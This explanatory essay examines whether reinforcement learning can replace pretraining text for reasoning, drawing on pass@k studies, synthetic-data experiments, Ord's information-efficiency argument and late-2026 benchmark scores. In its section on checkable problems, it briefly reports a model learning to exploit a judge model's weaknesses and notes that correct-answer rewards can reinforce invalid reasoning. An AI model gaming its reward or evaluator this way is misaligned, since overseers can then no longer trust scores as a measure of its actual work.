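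Yue and colleagues found this pattern throughout their tests of maths, code and questions about images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. The base models could also already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote. Six different reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, but imitating a stronger model extended the range of problems a model could solve.

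Lucky guesses could explain part of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing uniformly at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts (own arithmetic). Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. Five of the six clear cases included at least one valid argument. The sample is small, but the results on coding problems also suggest more than luck, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

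These results make pretraining look better. If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, then the base model could already produce every argument the trained model can, having learned only from text. But it was very unlikely to produce a good solution on a given attempt, and it couldn't distinguish that solution from the hundreds of bad ones. Whether that counts as being able to reason is partly a matter of definition, but the base model isn't much use to someone who needs an answer and has no answer key.

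Other researchers dispute that practice adds nothing. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a 2025 project called ProRL found that longer reinforcement learning let a model solve some problems that the base model had failed even with many attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints from early in pretraining. On GSM8K, the trained models did better both with a single attempt and with 32, which would not happen if practice only concentrated a model on solutions it already found often. But in many of Yue and colleagues' comparisons, the base model needed more than 32 attempts to catch up.

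### What text has to supply first

Nobody knows exactly which kinds of reasoning a web corpus contains, so it is hard to tell whether a trained model has learned something new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all the text themselves. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial maths problems, then used reinforcement learning on other problems. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, to rule out lucky guesses.

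In one experiment, the pretraining problems took 2 to 10 operations to solve. The effect of reinforcement learning depended on how far the test problems exceeded that range.

| Operations in the test problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | solves nearly all in 128 attempts | better on the first attempt, no better in 128 |
| 11 to 14 | solves some in 128 attempts | solves more in 128 attempts, if it practised at this level |
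| 15 to 20 | solves almost none | solves more in 128 attempts, if it practised on 11 to 14 |

Reinforcement learning raised the share of problems the model solved within 128 attempts by as much as 42 percentage points. The model had to practise on problems at the edge of its ability, which it failed at first but could occasionally solve. Zhang and colleagues think this explains why studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities. Yue and colleagues tested models on school and competition maths, which web text covers well, while the studies that found new abilities used tasks that pretraining data barely covered.

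Another experiment comes closest to measuring how much a model must learn from text before reinforcement learning can work. The researchers put the same arithmetic in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The pretraining text had problems of every length for one setting, but only the simplest, with two operations, for the other. The researchers varied the number of these simple problems. Reinforcement learning then used problems from both settings, with up to 20 operations.

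When the simple examples made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models could not transfer their skill to the rarer setting. At 1%, they could, even on problems with 20 operations. The models had to see the basic pieces in text, but not combinations of them. On the longer problems, their correct solutions were often structured differently from those they had learned in the other setting.

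The threshold was between 10 million and 100 million tokens. The implication for web text depends on whether the amount or the share matters. If a model needs 100 million tokens of simple examples, that is only 0.0007% of a corpus as large as Llama 3's, but if it needs 1% of the corpus, that is 150 billion tokens for every such setting (own arithmetic), and few subjects have that much text. The experiment changed the amount and the share together, so its results don't show which one matters. Huang and colleagues' finding that rare tasks survive better in larger models suggests that the share required may fall as models grow, but nobody has repeated this experiment at the size of a commercial model.

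Training to predict text still helped after models had learned the basics. With the same total compute, models that trained on text containing harder problems and then practised did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than models that only practised. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) describes similar gains in real models from training on a small amount of reasoning text between pretraining and reinforcement learning, but notes that such studies used small datasets and narrow tasks.

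For real models, the base model's existing ability seems to be the best predictor of whether reinforcement learning will work. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, checkpoints that solved more problems when given several attempts before reinforcement learning generally solved more afterwards. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found that three Qwen models ranked in roughly the same order before and after training on medical questions, but three models are too few to establish a rule.

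### One bit per attempt

Reinforcement learning saves text by using more compute. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated how inefficient this tradeoff is in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, but a partly trained model can already predict much of the text. Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token remain to be learned for most of the training run.

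In reinforcement learning, a whole attempt ends in a single pass or fail. If the chance of passing is q, the result carries on average

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when the model passes half the time, 0.47 bits when it passes one time in ten and 0.08 bits when it passes one time in a hundred (own arithmetic). Ord assumes that an attempt takes more than 10,000 tokens, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token, or some 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For tasks that take a million tokens, the ratio is about 3 million.

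He checks the figure of 3 bits against GPT-4, which he takes to have about 10^12 parameters and 10^13 training tokens. At roughly 30 bits of storage per parameter, that is 3 bits per token. The check is weak because a parameter can hold much more than a model actually stores in it. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, which would be only 0.2 bits per token (own arithmetic). That shrinks the ratio by a factor of 15, but a very large gap remains.

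A stronger objection is that bits are a poor measure of what a model gains. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts gave it at most 5.3 million bits from the answer checker, about enough to store one novel as plain text. By Ord's estimate, pretraining had offered 44 trillion bits, some 8 million times as many (own arithmetic). Yet training on those few bits raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. Ord acknowledges that his figures are upper limits, that partial credit could provide more than one bit per attempt, and that much of what pretraining offers, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, is worth little.

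The small number of bits fits the idea that practice mostly selects among things a model can already do, since choosing a method takes far less information than describing one from scratch. Ord expects reinforcement learning to make models much better in the subjects developers train on and to improve them less elsewhere, whereas pretraining improved them on thousands of subjects at once.

The evidence on breadth is mixed. The *LIMO* model's extra training covered only maths and included no Chinese problems, but the model improved on Chinese school exams, and its score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 48.0% to 66.7%. Ord could reply that this breadth came from pretraining and the 817 solutions only brought it out.

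The inefficiency matters less to the question of text than it first seems, because developers can buy more computing power but not another internet's worth of text. A fixed disadvantage, however large, would mean that practice needs more computing power, not that it is impossible. But the disadvantage grows as models improve, because harder tasks take longer attempts, so each bit of information takes more computation.

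### Scores in late 2026

Language models now score much higher on reasoning tests than GPT-3, which struggled to tell whether one sentence followed from another. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of research-level maths problems. Epoch had corrected errors in the collection in June, leaving 43 problems in this tier, and now considers the tier too easy to be informative.

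ARC-AGI-3 instead tests whether a model can work out for itself the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects every model to the test in the same way. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which used features designed by OpenAI to manage what the model keeps in its context.

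That 37-point difference came from software around the model, not from its training text. A final score reflects the corpus, any machine-written text, the practice, the time the model gets to reason, and the tools around it. It therefore shows that existing text is enough when developers add all the rest, but not that the same corpus would have been enough for a model that only learned to predict it. DeepSeek's figures give a better idea of what practice adds, because they measure one model before and after it. After pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens, the model scored 15.6% on AIME, far above guessing but far below its score after practice.

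### Will checkable problems run out?

If practice can stand in for text, developers need a supply of problems that have answers a program can check and are neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Suitable problems run out quickly, because each improvement in the model makes more of them too easy, including competition problems that people took decades to write. More than half of the 51,581 usable questions that Muennighoff and colleagues had collected could already be solved by at least one of two Qwen2.5 models.

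A shortage of problems does not look close in mathematics and programming. Models can attempt the same problem many times and still gain from it. Wang and colleagues trained a model on the sail problem for about 1.4 million attempts (own arithmetic) before it began to produce gibberish on that problem, and its answers to other problems stayed readable even then. Programs can also generate new problems, such as the train problems in *SLR*. DeepSeek used logic puzzles written by programs. It also had one of its models write test cases for programming problems, and kept the test cases that correct solutions passed and faulty ones failed.

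The need for a checker is a more serious constraint. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training because it could not easily determine whether they were correct. A program can check a proof written in a formal language, but most proofs are in prose. For writing, DeepSeek used another model as the judge, but only for a few hundred steps, because the model being trained learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Legal arguments and historical explanations have no answer key, and developers still depend most on human writing for these kinds of reasoning.

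Even with a reliable answer key, rewarding correct answers can reinforce bad reasoning, since a model may reach the right number through invalid steps. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded correct steps as well as correct answers, accuracy on the first attempt rose by 4 to 5 percentage points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. They knew the correct steps because they had generated the problems. For textbook problems, someone would have to write out the steps or build a program to judge them.

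Feedback on long tasks can be slow. A maths answer takes a fraction of a second to check, but it may take months to find out whether a research project or a business plan was any good. A model that learned such work only from its results would get at most one bit of information per project, which is the situation behind Cotra's longest horizons. Models may escape this limit if skills they practise on short problems carry over to long ones, or if developers can find ways to check the work before it is finished.
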